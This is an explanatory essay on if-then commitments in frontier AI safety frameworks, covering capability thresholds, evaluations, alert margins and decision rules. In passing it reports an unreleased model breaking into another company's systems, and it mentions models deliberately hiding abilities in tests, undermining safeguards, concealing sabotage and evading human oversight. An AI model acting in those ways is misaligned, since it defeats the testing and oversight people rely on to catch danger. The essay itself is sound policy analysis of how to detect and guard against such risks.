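# Conditional triggers in frontier AI safety frameworks and how to act on evidence that is not yet confirmed

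## What a conditional trigger is and how AI developers came to use them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out what it will do if one of them turns out to be dangerous. The frameworks cover large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, or AI systems that act beyond human control. Most rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated condition holds. The trigger is the condition together with the rule for deciding that it holds. Anthropic published the first framework from a major developer in September 2023, and its main competitors followed within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them.

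Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and explained it a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The primer centers on one commitment, about a model that could walk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky argued that a trained person on a modest budget can already make some of these weapons, and that the main protection is that few people have the training and hardly any of them want to use it that way. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make the training unnecessary. The developer of such a model therefore promises to release it only in forms from which a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and to store it only where a terrorist would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy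 the model nor keep it.

### The parts of the commitment

Karnofsky put figures on the condition, because "could help a novice" would settle very little on its own. His novice has a college education but no deep experience in the field, and has about six months and perhaps $50,000 to spend. The model meets the condition if its advice gives that person a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing the weapon. He did not specify how much damage makes a weapon catastrophic, but offered the Covid-19 pandemic as a point of reference. The level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards is called the capability threshold (Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire"). His figures are illustrations, and the companies were vaguer. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model reached the "high" level for such weapons if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to anyone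 with basic training in a relevant field, but the framework did not quantify "meaningfully".

To learn whether a model has reached the threshold, a developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Nobody can run the test that would answer Karnofsky's question directly, which would give half of a group of novices the model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, tell them all to make and release the weapon, and count the successes. Researchers use substitutes instead. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but involve an organism that does not spread between people, which takes months and costs money. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat and note where volunteers most need help. Or they can ask the model itself biology and chemistry questions, which is quick and cheap and was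 the usual practice when Karnofsky wrote.

Test designers deliberately use questions that are easier than advising on a weapon, because a model that answers them badly is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser. A high score may mean the model is dangerous, or it may reflect only broad knowledge of biology. These inexpensive tests are therefore much less informative about strong models than about weak ones, and models have kept getting stronger.

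Someone then has to review the results and decide whether the condition has been met. Karnofsky said little about this step beyond noting that some companies inform their boards and intend to commission outside audits. OpenAI was more explicit. Its Preparedness team ran the tests and reported monthly, and a Safety Advisory Group weighed the evidence and recommended a course of action. The chief executive or a delegate then made the decision, so by default the head of the company that wanted to sell a product also judged whether it was too dangerous to sell. The board of directors could reverse that decision. The executives could also decide without the advisory group, so that it could not block a decision by stalling.

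The response in Karnofsky's example has two parts because a dangerous model can do harm by two routes. A customer might coax the advice out of the released product. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which are measures that keep a dangerous ability from doing harm. The most familiar safeguard is training the model to refuse. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or another program score them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models better at programming and other skills, so it can create a danger as well as restrain one. Users still find phrasings, called jailbreaks, that get round the refusals, so developers add automatic filters and monitoring.

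The other route is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters, and can also train away its refusals. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) estimated that this further training would almost certainly cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A developer that releases an open model, by publishing its weights, gives everyone the same abilities. Karnofsky saw a case for a commitment never to publish the weights of a model past this threshold, though he thought the benefits of open models left the question unsettled.

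The promise also needs a deadline. In Karnofsky's proposal, a developer needs protections against misuse before it deploys a model and security before it stores one. Because a model is stored as soon as it exists, the security has to be ready first. He added that in practice a developer would probably have to pause further development when warning signs appeared. Anthropic adopted the same order, requiring security measures before it trained a dangerous model and misuse protections before it deployed one.

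"Deployment" here means both release and internal deployment. In a release, people outside the company get access through an app, a programming interface or a download. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model for research or writing code, often before any outsider has seen it. A deadline that counts only from the release does not cover that earlier period. Anthropic applied its misuse protections to both, and promised to log internal use and keep the logs for at least 30 days. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, extends to internal deployment in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

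OpenAI's 2023 framework also allowed a forecast to trigger action. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a better way of prompting and project that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity within six months. Training stops until safeguards are ready, even though no model has reached that level.

Finally, Karnofsky suggested that early, voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would free a developer from its commitment if a rival that had made none was close to building more capable models. Without such a clause, careful companies might stop while careless ones carried on, but the clause also gives a company under competitive pressure a way out of its commitment.

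### Why developers made promises about future evidence

Fixed rules, such as a ban on training models beyond a certain size or one security standard for every large model, were another option for reducing these dangers in 2023, but they depend on a judgment about how near the danger is. People who expected catastrophe from the next generation or two of models would find most fixed rules too weak, and people who thought the worry premature would find them a needless expense. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) pitched conditional promises to both groups: development would halt where tests found dangerous capabilities and continue where they did not. A year later, Karnofsky described the same bargain, in which people who are alarmed expect strong safeguards soon and sceptics expect to pay for little beyond the testing.

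The AI policy newsletter Transformer called the approach "worldview-agnostic" during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Many of the bill's critics demanded "evidence-based" policy, and some of them meant no policy until the risks were shown to be real. A conditional rule largely meets that demand, because its restrictions apply only once the evidence arrives. Until then, a company only has to write a plan and test its models. The approach also addresses the obvious objection to waiting for evidence, which is that the most convincing evidence of a catastrophe would be the catastrophe.

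Developers also had practical reasons to use conditional triggers. They do not know beforehand what a new model will be able to do. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of developing a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost. Rules written for the cars already on the road would not help much. Safeguards, especially security, also take a long time to build, and a company that has written down what it will need at each level of ability can start hiring for it. The record on this point is fairly good. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) credited its policy with forcing it to develop much better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content.

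Two people can agree, however, that a developer must do Y if its model can do X, and still disagree about what would show that the model can do X. Their dispute about whether danger is near then becomes a dispute about test results, when a product is waiting to be released. METR made its own claim conditional on tests being "sufficiently accurate". Karnofsky conceded that it will probably never be possible to entirely rule out a given model having a dangerous ability, and that people who think the risk is huge and imminent are unlikely to find any such framework cautious enough. Some of them had already objected to METR's post, which METR revised a month after publication because readers worried that it presented conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause.

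Conditional triggers work best where harm would come from a few discrete, preventable catastrophes. For harms that build up over many small incidents, Karnofsky thought it might be better to watch and react.

### From voluntary policies to legal requirements

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, but the ideas came from METR, then still called ARC Evals, which Anthropic thanked for substantial advice. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Level 1 included programs that only play chess, and level 2 included the chatbots of the day. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human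 help. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. It also said it would pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic (2023) compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the Preparedness Framework, which graded models' risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

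Google DeepMind introduced its framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and promised tests that would give warning before a model reached them. The responses were less definite than the triggers because, as Karnofsky observed, Google DeepMind had not yet matched safeguards to levels and would choose them case by case.

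The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) followed four days later. Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments, including Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and more organisations joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a framework stating which risks it considered intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below that level.

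By February 2026, Anthropic could cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as measures that had begun to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, though requiring a developer to publish its commitments does not by itself require it to keep them. The commitments have also changed over time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, including the February 2026 rewrite that turned some firm commitments into public goals.

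### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can fail in two ways. In a false alarm, it fires although the danger is absent, and the developer holds back a useful product and spends money on unnecessary protection. This may happen when a model scores well on test questions because it memorised the answers from its training data. In a missed alarm, the danger is present but the trigger fires too late or not at all. This can happen because the testers prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools, or because the model had learned to refuse. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model might decline a dangerous task in a test even though it could do it.

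Lowering a test's pass mark reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. Reducing both would require a better test, and METR acknowledged at the outset that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch the early signs without constantly sounding false alarms.

The decision has proved less clear-cut than the early frameworks made it look, because the evidence is seldom conclusive when the decision is due. Anthropic reported in 2026 that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it was substantially unsure whether they had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not make a strong case that the risk was high either. In such cases it had put the stricter safeguards in place as a precaution.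 It also supported an extensive laboratory trial to get a firmer answer, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

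## Writing the condition and setting the alarm early enough

A good condition for an if-then commitment is relevant, meaning that it holds exactly when the danger is present, and checkable, meaning that people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether it holds. Drafters usually have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

### What a condition can refer to

The most relevant condition would be the risk itself, meaning the chance of a catastrophe weighted by the damage it would do. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) used rough figures of this kind to choose which dangers deserve a trigger. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He wrote that, in principle, the safeguards should prevent more expected damage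 than they cost, and the cost includes the benefits people lose when a useful model is delayed.

But nobody can determine such a number from the model alone, because it also depends on how many people want to do harm, what else they lack, and how everyone else reacts. Karnofsky gave the example of a model that is very good at fraud. Early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, which would keep the total damage modest. Careful analysts can disagree widely about such a chain of guesses, and Karnofsky expected judgment calls to play a large part however good the analysis became.

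A developer can check a condition about capability without making most of those guesses, because it concerns only what the model can do, which can be tested before any harm occurs. Whoever chose the threshold still had to make them, and they can go out of date. If the banks improve their defences, the threshold stays the same until someone rewrites it.

Drafters can also make the condition an event. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then cut its training systems off from the internet and extended its monitoring to most uses of its frontier models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A break-in is far easier to establish than an ability, and it settles whether the danger is merely theoretical. But a rule that waits for such an event does not protect the first victim. That may be tolerable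 for a breach that the company can contain and learn from, but not for an epidemic.

The easiest conditions to check are facts about how a company built a model or what it is about to do with it. Lawmakers have favoured the amount of computing power used in training, which a company can calculate before training starts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that such criteria may quickly go out of date. What a system can do increasingly depends on the software around the model and on how much computing power it uses while running, and a threshold for training compute measures neither. A regulator could keep updating the threshold, but they expected that to be difficult. They proposed that laws should apply to large developers as companies, whatever models they build. A company's size is easy to check and remains a usable criterion as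 techniques change, but it shows very little about whether the company's latest model is dangerous. Lawmakers can therefore use it to decide who must follow the rules, but not when a particular safeguard is due.

A threshold can be numerically precise without being checkable. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on a series of capability thresholds and that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. It proposed defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the uncertainty in the model's predictions of the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve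 human control*.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Perplexity would therefore be a much less relevant measure than a capability test. Outsiders also cannot yet verify it as they could a plain fact, because OpenAI computed its published figures on internal code. OpenAI did propose combining perplexity with other evaluations, and it wanted the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

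Conditions based on dates or stages of development avoid these problems. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company can tell that a release is coming without running a test. But reaching one of these stages triggers only a review, and the reviewers still have to judge whether the protections are good enough for what the model can do.

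Frameworks commonly, and sensibly, use an easily observed fact to decide when to assess a model and a finding about its capability to decide what to do. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements after training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so a company that trains with three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient increases its effective compute ninefold.

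Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, also contains a condition that rests partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later on. A system meets the condition if it has a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what it is doing, and if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. A developer can check reliance and access from its own records, and can change whether a system meets the condition by taking access away.

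### How the companies word their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tie their main safeguards to capability thresholds. Their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to compare, because each company describes who the model would help and what harm that help would make possible.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
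| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, first level (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Set scenarios |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (July 2026) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Not stated |
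| Anthropic, novel weapons (July 2026) | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |

The comparison in the last column can affect whether a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's first policy measured the increase in risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, while Google DeepMind's 2024 wording, which Karnofsky quoted, referred to "other means". If those other means include last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little to what was already available, and many small increases could add up to a dangerous level without any one model crossing the threshold. Comparing every new model with what was available in a fixed past year avoids this problem.

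Google DeepMind's later wording also makes a nominal capability threshold depend on a risk estimate again. To find "additional expected harm", someone has to estimate how often people would misuse the model and what harm would result. This makes the threshold more relevant but harder for an outsider to check.

The wording is getting more specific in places. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons concerned significant help to, for example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and damage far beyond that of Covid-19. The version in the table, which Anthropic introduced in May, describes the team and the specialist it would otherwise have to recruit, and lowers the scale of damage to something comparable to Covid-19 or worse. The description of the specialist is more useful to an evaluator than "significant help", because the evaluator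 can list what such a specialist does and test the model on it. For less novel weapons, none of the three companies gives a figure for how much help is too much, whereas Karnofsky gave one, a 10 percent chance of success.

OpenAI's current wording may change. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI still relied on the 2025 text when it placed its Astra model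 at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* restated that threshold as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to discover new vulnerabilities and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

A company has to choose which dangers need a threshold before it writes one. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and if the harm would be either immediate or impossible to repair. Karnofsky likewise favored thresholds for plausible threats with a high potential for damage, but he added that the safeguards should be hard to build. If an easy measure would remove the risk, a company should take it as soon as the risk looks possible rather than wait for a trigger.

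Requiring that a risk be measurable can exclude a danger simply because nobody has a good test for it. In 2025 OpenAI put the deliberate hiding of abilities in tests and the undermining of safeguards into a separate group of "research categories", which did not yet meet its criteria. It moved persuasion out of the framework and now deals with it through other policies. Karnofsky kept persuasion on his list by proposing a measure, the number of people who change their vote or take some other specific action for each dollar spent. His approach seems better where it is possible, since the lack of a test is no indication of how large the danger is.

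### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how much can depend on a few words. Anthropic worries that a model good enough to do this research would help build better models at an increasing pace, and that other dangerous abilities would then arrive quickly too. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition has needed repeated revision.

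In February 2026 Anthropic described the condition as AI compressing two years of progress in the field, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean AI doubling either the overall rate at which AI systems improve or the productivity of researchers. The second could happen much sooner, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. In April Anthropic said that it meant the first, and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

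Anthropic also explained the arithmetic. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means two years' growth in one, or about 81-fold (9 × 9). Taking "double" to mean 18-fold would set the threshold far too low.

The April wording compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, so its numerical test could be met even if AI was progressing no faster than before. Suppose that effective compute grew ninefold a year at its fastest, before AI contributed much to research. Suppose also that progress has since become harder, so that growth would now be threefold a year without AI's help but stays at ninefold with it. Without that help, ninefold growth would take two years instead of one, so AI has doubled the rate of progress and the test is met.

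Anthropic decided in July that such a case should not count. Progress must now also be double the fastest extended rate seen before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models, which in the example would mean 81-fold growth. It reasoned that if other factors keep slowing progress while AI speeds it up, the trend might continue without runaway acceleration. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

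The new comparison is at least with progress that happened, whereas nobody can observe what progress would have been without AI. It also makes the threshold harder to cross, which could soon matter. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that figure refers to overall progress, it falls just short of the April test, and the July test would also require a comparison with the past record.

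In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance. It said that prespecified evaluations might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe. This still requires judgment, and Anthropic acknowledged that one developer's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's.

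### Tests that stand in for the danger

However well a threshold is worded, a developer cannot safely try out the dangerous act it describes. Karnofsky proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons threshold, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive to run, but describing it is useful even before anyone runs it, because the description clarifies what "meaningful assistance" means.

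Evaluators then use the limit eval to design tests that are easier to run. They look for something a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval, such as answering an amateur's questions about why a laboratory procedure has failed. If the model cannot do that, it would fail the limit eval too, and it probably lacks the dangerous ability. If it can, the evaluators have to move on to a harder test, up to the limit eval itself, which is the last in the series.

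The inference from failure depends on two premises. The first is that the skill is necessary, but a model might find a route to the weapon that avoids it. The second is that the model failed because it could not do the task, not because the testers failed to draw out its full ability. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

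Sometimes a test for one dangerous ability can also give warning of another. Karnofsky left several candidates off his list because a different threshold would give warning of them. For a similar reason, Anthropic tests for automated research only in AI. Automating energy, robotics or weapons development could also be dangerous, but AI research suits current models' strengths and is easier to assess, so the ability should appear there first. This reasoning is plausible, but it would fail if a model specialised in some other field.

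Karnofsky also considered what to do when a model passes the limit eval. The model might still be harmless in practice, because it could succeed in a controlled setting and fail in the world, but no practical test would remain that could show it was harmless. He argued that a developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability, and put costly safeguards in place.

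### The safety margin

Detecting a dangerous ability on the day it appears is too late if the safeguards are not ready. Developers therefore set an alert threshold below the capability threshold. The gap between the two is the safety margin, and how large it should be depends on how much a model's ability can grow before the safeguards are in place.

Suppose an ability doubles every four months, and the developer tests for it every three months and needs two months to install safeguards. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert threshold on the day of a test. The next test catches it three months later, and the safeguards are ready two months after that. In those five months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4. For the safeguards to be ready by the time the ability reaches the dangerous level, the developer has to set the alert threshold at 1/2.4 of that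 level, or about 42 percent.

In general, the alert should be set at the dangerous level multiplied by 2^(−(T + S)/D), where T is the time between tests, S is the time needed to install safeguards and D is the doubling time. Small changes in these figures change the alert level a lot.

| Case | Growth before protection | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, safeguards in 2, doubling in 4 | 2.4-fold | 42% |
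| The same, with tests every month | 1.7-fold | 59% |
| The same, with tests every 6 months | 4-fold | 25% |
| The same, with safeguards that take 6 months | 4.8-fold | 21% |
| The same as the first, but doubling in 3 months | 3.2-fold | 31% |

The last case is the most worrying, because a developer controls its testing schedule but can only estimate the doubling time. If it sets the alert at 42 percent and the ability turns out to double every three months, the ability will already be a third above the dangerous level when the safeguards are ready. AI that speeds up AI research would cause this error in every field at once.

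Anthropic's first policy expressed the margin in effective compute instead of months. It called for tests after each fourfold increase and a sixfold buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level. If a model was just below the warning level at one test, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, which left that much room for installing safeguards.

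The rule was clear, but Anthropic could not show that it was following it. To establish a sixfold buffer, evaluators have to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would perform on the same tests. After a year, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal for the time being, because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic dropped the figure and called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results.

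In the same revision, Anthropic doubled the allowance for improvements made after training from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. Better tests are worth having, but with the example's figures, moving from three months to six would mean lowering the alert from 42 percent to 25 percent. A developer that lengthens the interval without lowering the alert loses part of its margin.

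Google DeepMind builds the margin into its framework with "alert thresholds." It runs early warning evaluations and sets each threshold to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Taken literally, this covers only the interval between tests, so the margin must also include the time needed to install safeguards.

These calculations all assume that growth is steady and that test scores are on a scale where doubling is meaningful. A score of 60 percent on a multiple-choice test, for example, cannot double. Models also arrive one at a time, and a new one may jump from below the alert level to past the dangerous level, in which case no reasonable margin would have helped. A lower alert level also causes more false alarms, which is a good reason to keep the first response small. Anthropic did this in 2024 for a model's ability to copy itself and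 operate without human help. It had treated this ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but decided that the level it had first considered did not justify them. It made the ability a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation instead. Anthropic has since suggested that it might also need earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

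### Decision dates in flood planning

Planners who adapt coasts and rivers to climate change face a similar calculation over decades. They do not know how fast the sea will rise, and a barrier built too early or too large wastes a lot of money. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to plan without settling on one forecast. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer be adequate. A dike might be enough until the sea has risen by half a metre, whether that takes thirty years or eighty. They then choose signposts, the quantities to monitor, and triggers, the values at which to start the next measure.

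The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods works this way. The latest safe date for a decision is the date when the present defences would become inadequate, minus the time needed to plan and build their replacement. The agency expects to need an improved or new Thames Barrier by about 2070. A project of that size takes around thirty years, so the agency has to choose between them by about 2040. It also monitors the sea level and other indicators, and if the water rises faster than expected, both dates become earlier.

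The rule for AI uses the same calculation in a different form. Suppose a model's ability is at an eighth of the dangerous level and doubles every four months. It will reach that level in three doublings, or twelve months. Testing and installation take five months, so the alarm has to sound by month seven, when the ability will be at 42 percent of the dangerous level.

Flood planners have an easier task than AI developers. Tide gauges measure sea level directly, sea level rises gradually, and an error of two years hardly matters when the lead time is thirty. An AI developer with a lead time of five months has an imperfect measure and little room for error. It can still borrow the planners' habit of recalculating the decision date whenever new measurements come in, instead of fixing an alert once.

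### Waiting periods that need no finding of danger

A waiting period that applies to every developer removes the need to forecast growth. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one for AI that helps build its own successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists "speed limits" on this process among five principles for legislation. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though research on safety and security may go ahead. Mynavi News reported that the law he proposed would impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days on models that represent a large advance, and that the responsible agency could extend it.

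The wait starts when a training run ends, so nobody has to show that the model is dangerous or agree on what "double the rate of progress" means. Someone still has to judge whether the model advances the frontier, but that is much easier. The wait gives researchers time to study the model before it can contribute to the next one. In the worked example, safeguards took two months to install. For this one use of the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover that time however fast the model's abilities were growing, but a wait of 14 days would not.

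Because the rule is simple, it imposes the same wait on every frontier model, whether harmless or alarming. When the wait ends, the developer may go ahead even if the researchers have learned nothing, unless a regulator steps in. The wait also does nothing about misuse or theft. Amodei evidently did not think it could replace capability conditions, because another of his principles would let authorities block the training or use of models that reach a given capability level without meeting the matching safety standards.

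Critics have attacked the length of the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that a runaway process might take six more generations of models, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Under the proposed law, the waits would total 12 to 18 months. That is a more serious delay, but still far short of the many years of slowdown that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers necessary to make the risk very small. Amodei called the 14 days a small first step, and Anthropic may lengthen them.

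The voluntary version is also harder to check than it looks, because only Anthropic knows when a training run ended. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, pointed out that Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work rather than capabilities work. The distinction is often unclear, since a better method for finding a model's mistakes can also be used to train a more capable one. Amodei wants the law to require outside evaluators with the same access as employees. They could confirm the dates fairly easily, but to police the exemption they would have to judge the purpose of individual research projects.

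## How strong the evidence must be before acting

A developer can follow a waiting period without judging whether a model is dangerous. Most other commitments require that judgment, and test results are rarely conclusive. How much evidence is enough should depend on the harm that would result from a false alarm or a missed danger.

### The action threshold

Suppose that the required safeguards cost the developer C whether or not the model is dangerous, and that they avert a loss of L if it is. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Without the safeguards, the expected loss is p × L, so acting is better on average whenever p × L is greater than C. This means the developer should act whenever p is above C/L, which is the action threshold. If the loss would be a hundred times the cost of the safeguards, any probability above 1 percent justifies them.

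Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström. J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier formally derived the rule in 1955, and Allan Murphy later used the model to measure what forecasts are worth to the people who rely on them. Thompson's *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (1972) applied it to weather losses across the American economy. At the time, most forecasts stated only whether bad weather was coming. Thompson estimated that businesses would save $322 million a year if forecasters also gave them probabilities to compare with their own costs, and a further $417 million if the science improved until nobody made a wrong decision.

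In practice, the ratio of the cost of acting to the loss it prevents is often low. Richardson collected values of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A council that follows the last figure sends out its lorries once the chance of ice passes one in eight. On nights close to that threshold, about seven trips in eight are unnecessary. When a missed event costs much more than a false alarm, a well-chosen threshold produces many false alarms.

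Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) built on a formula that *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives as 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Treating a healthy patient wastes the cost of treatment, so H equals C. Treating an ill patient averts L but still costs C, so B equals L − C. The formula then becomes C/L.

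In the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues use, the less effective a treatment is, the higher the probability of disease must be to justify it. The same applies to safeguards. If they avert only half the loss, the action threshold doubles. Developers consider the effect of safeguards separately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their frameworks commonly require an evaluation of the model's capabilities before safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards.

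Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the loss, which a developer could easily do. If p is the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, then L has to be the average loss from a model that has it, including cases where nobody misuses it. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 2,000 and one such model in a hundred would lead to an attack. L is then 20. A developer that also lowered p because attacks are rare would be counting their rarity twice. Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" makes this mistake easy, because expected harm already includes the chance of misuse.

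### What a test result does to the probability

The figures in this example are invented. Safeguards cost 1 and avert a loss of 20 if the model is dangerous, so the action threshold is 5 percent. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerous (the prior probability). Its test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 percent of safe ones.

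Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 270 flagged models, 90 are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 33 percent chance of being dangerous. Of the 730 models the test does not flag, 10 are dangerous, or 1.4 percent. The developer should add the safeguards after a positive result because 33 percent is far above the action threshold, even though the model is still twice as likely to be safe as dangerous. The developer can leave them out after a negative result.

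| Prior probability of danger | Dangerous models the test catches | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 90% | 66% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 22% | 6.5% |

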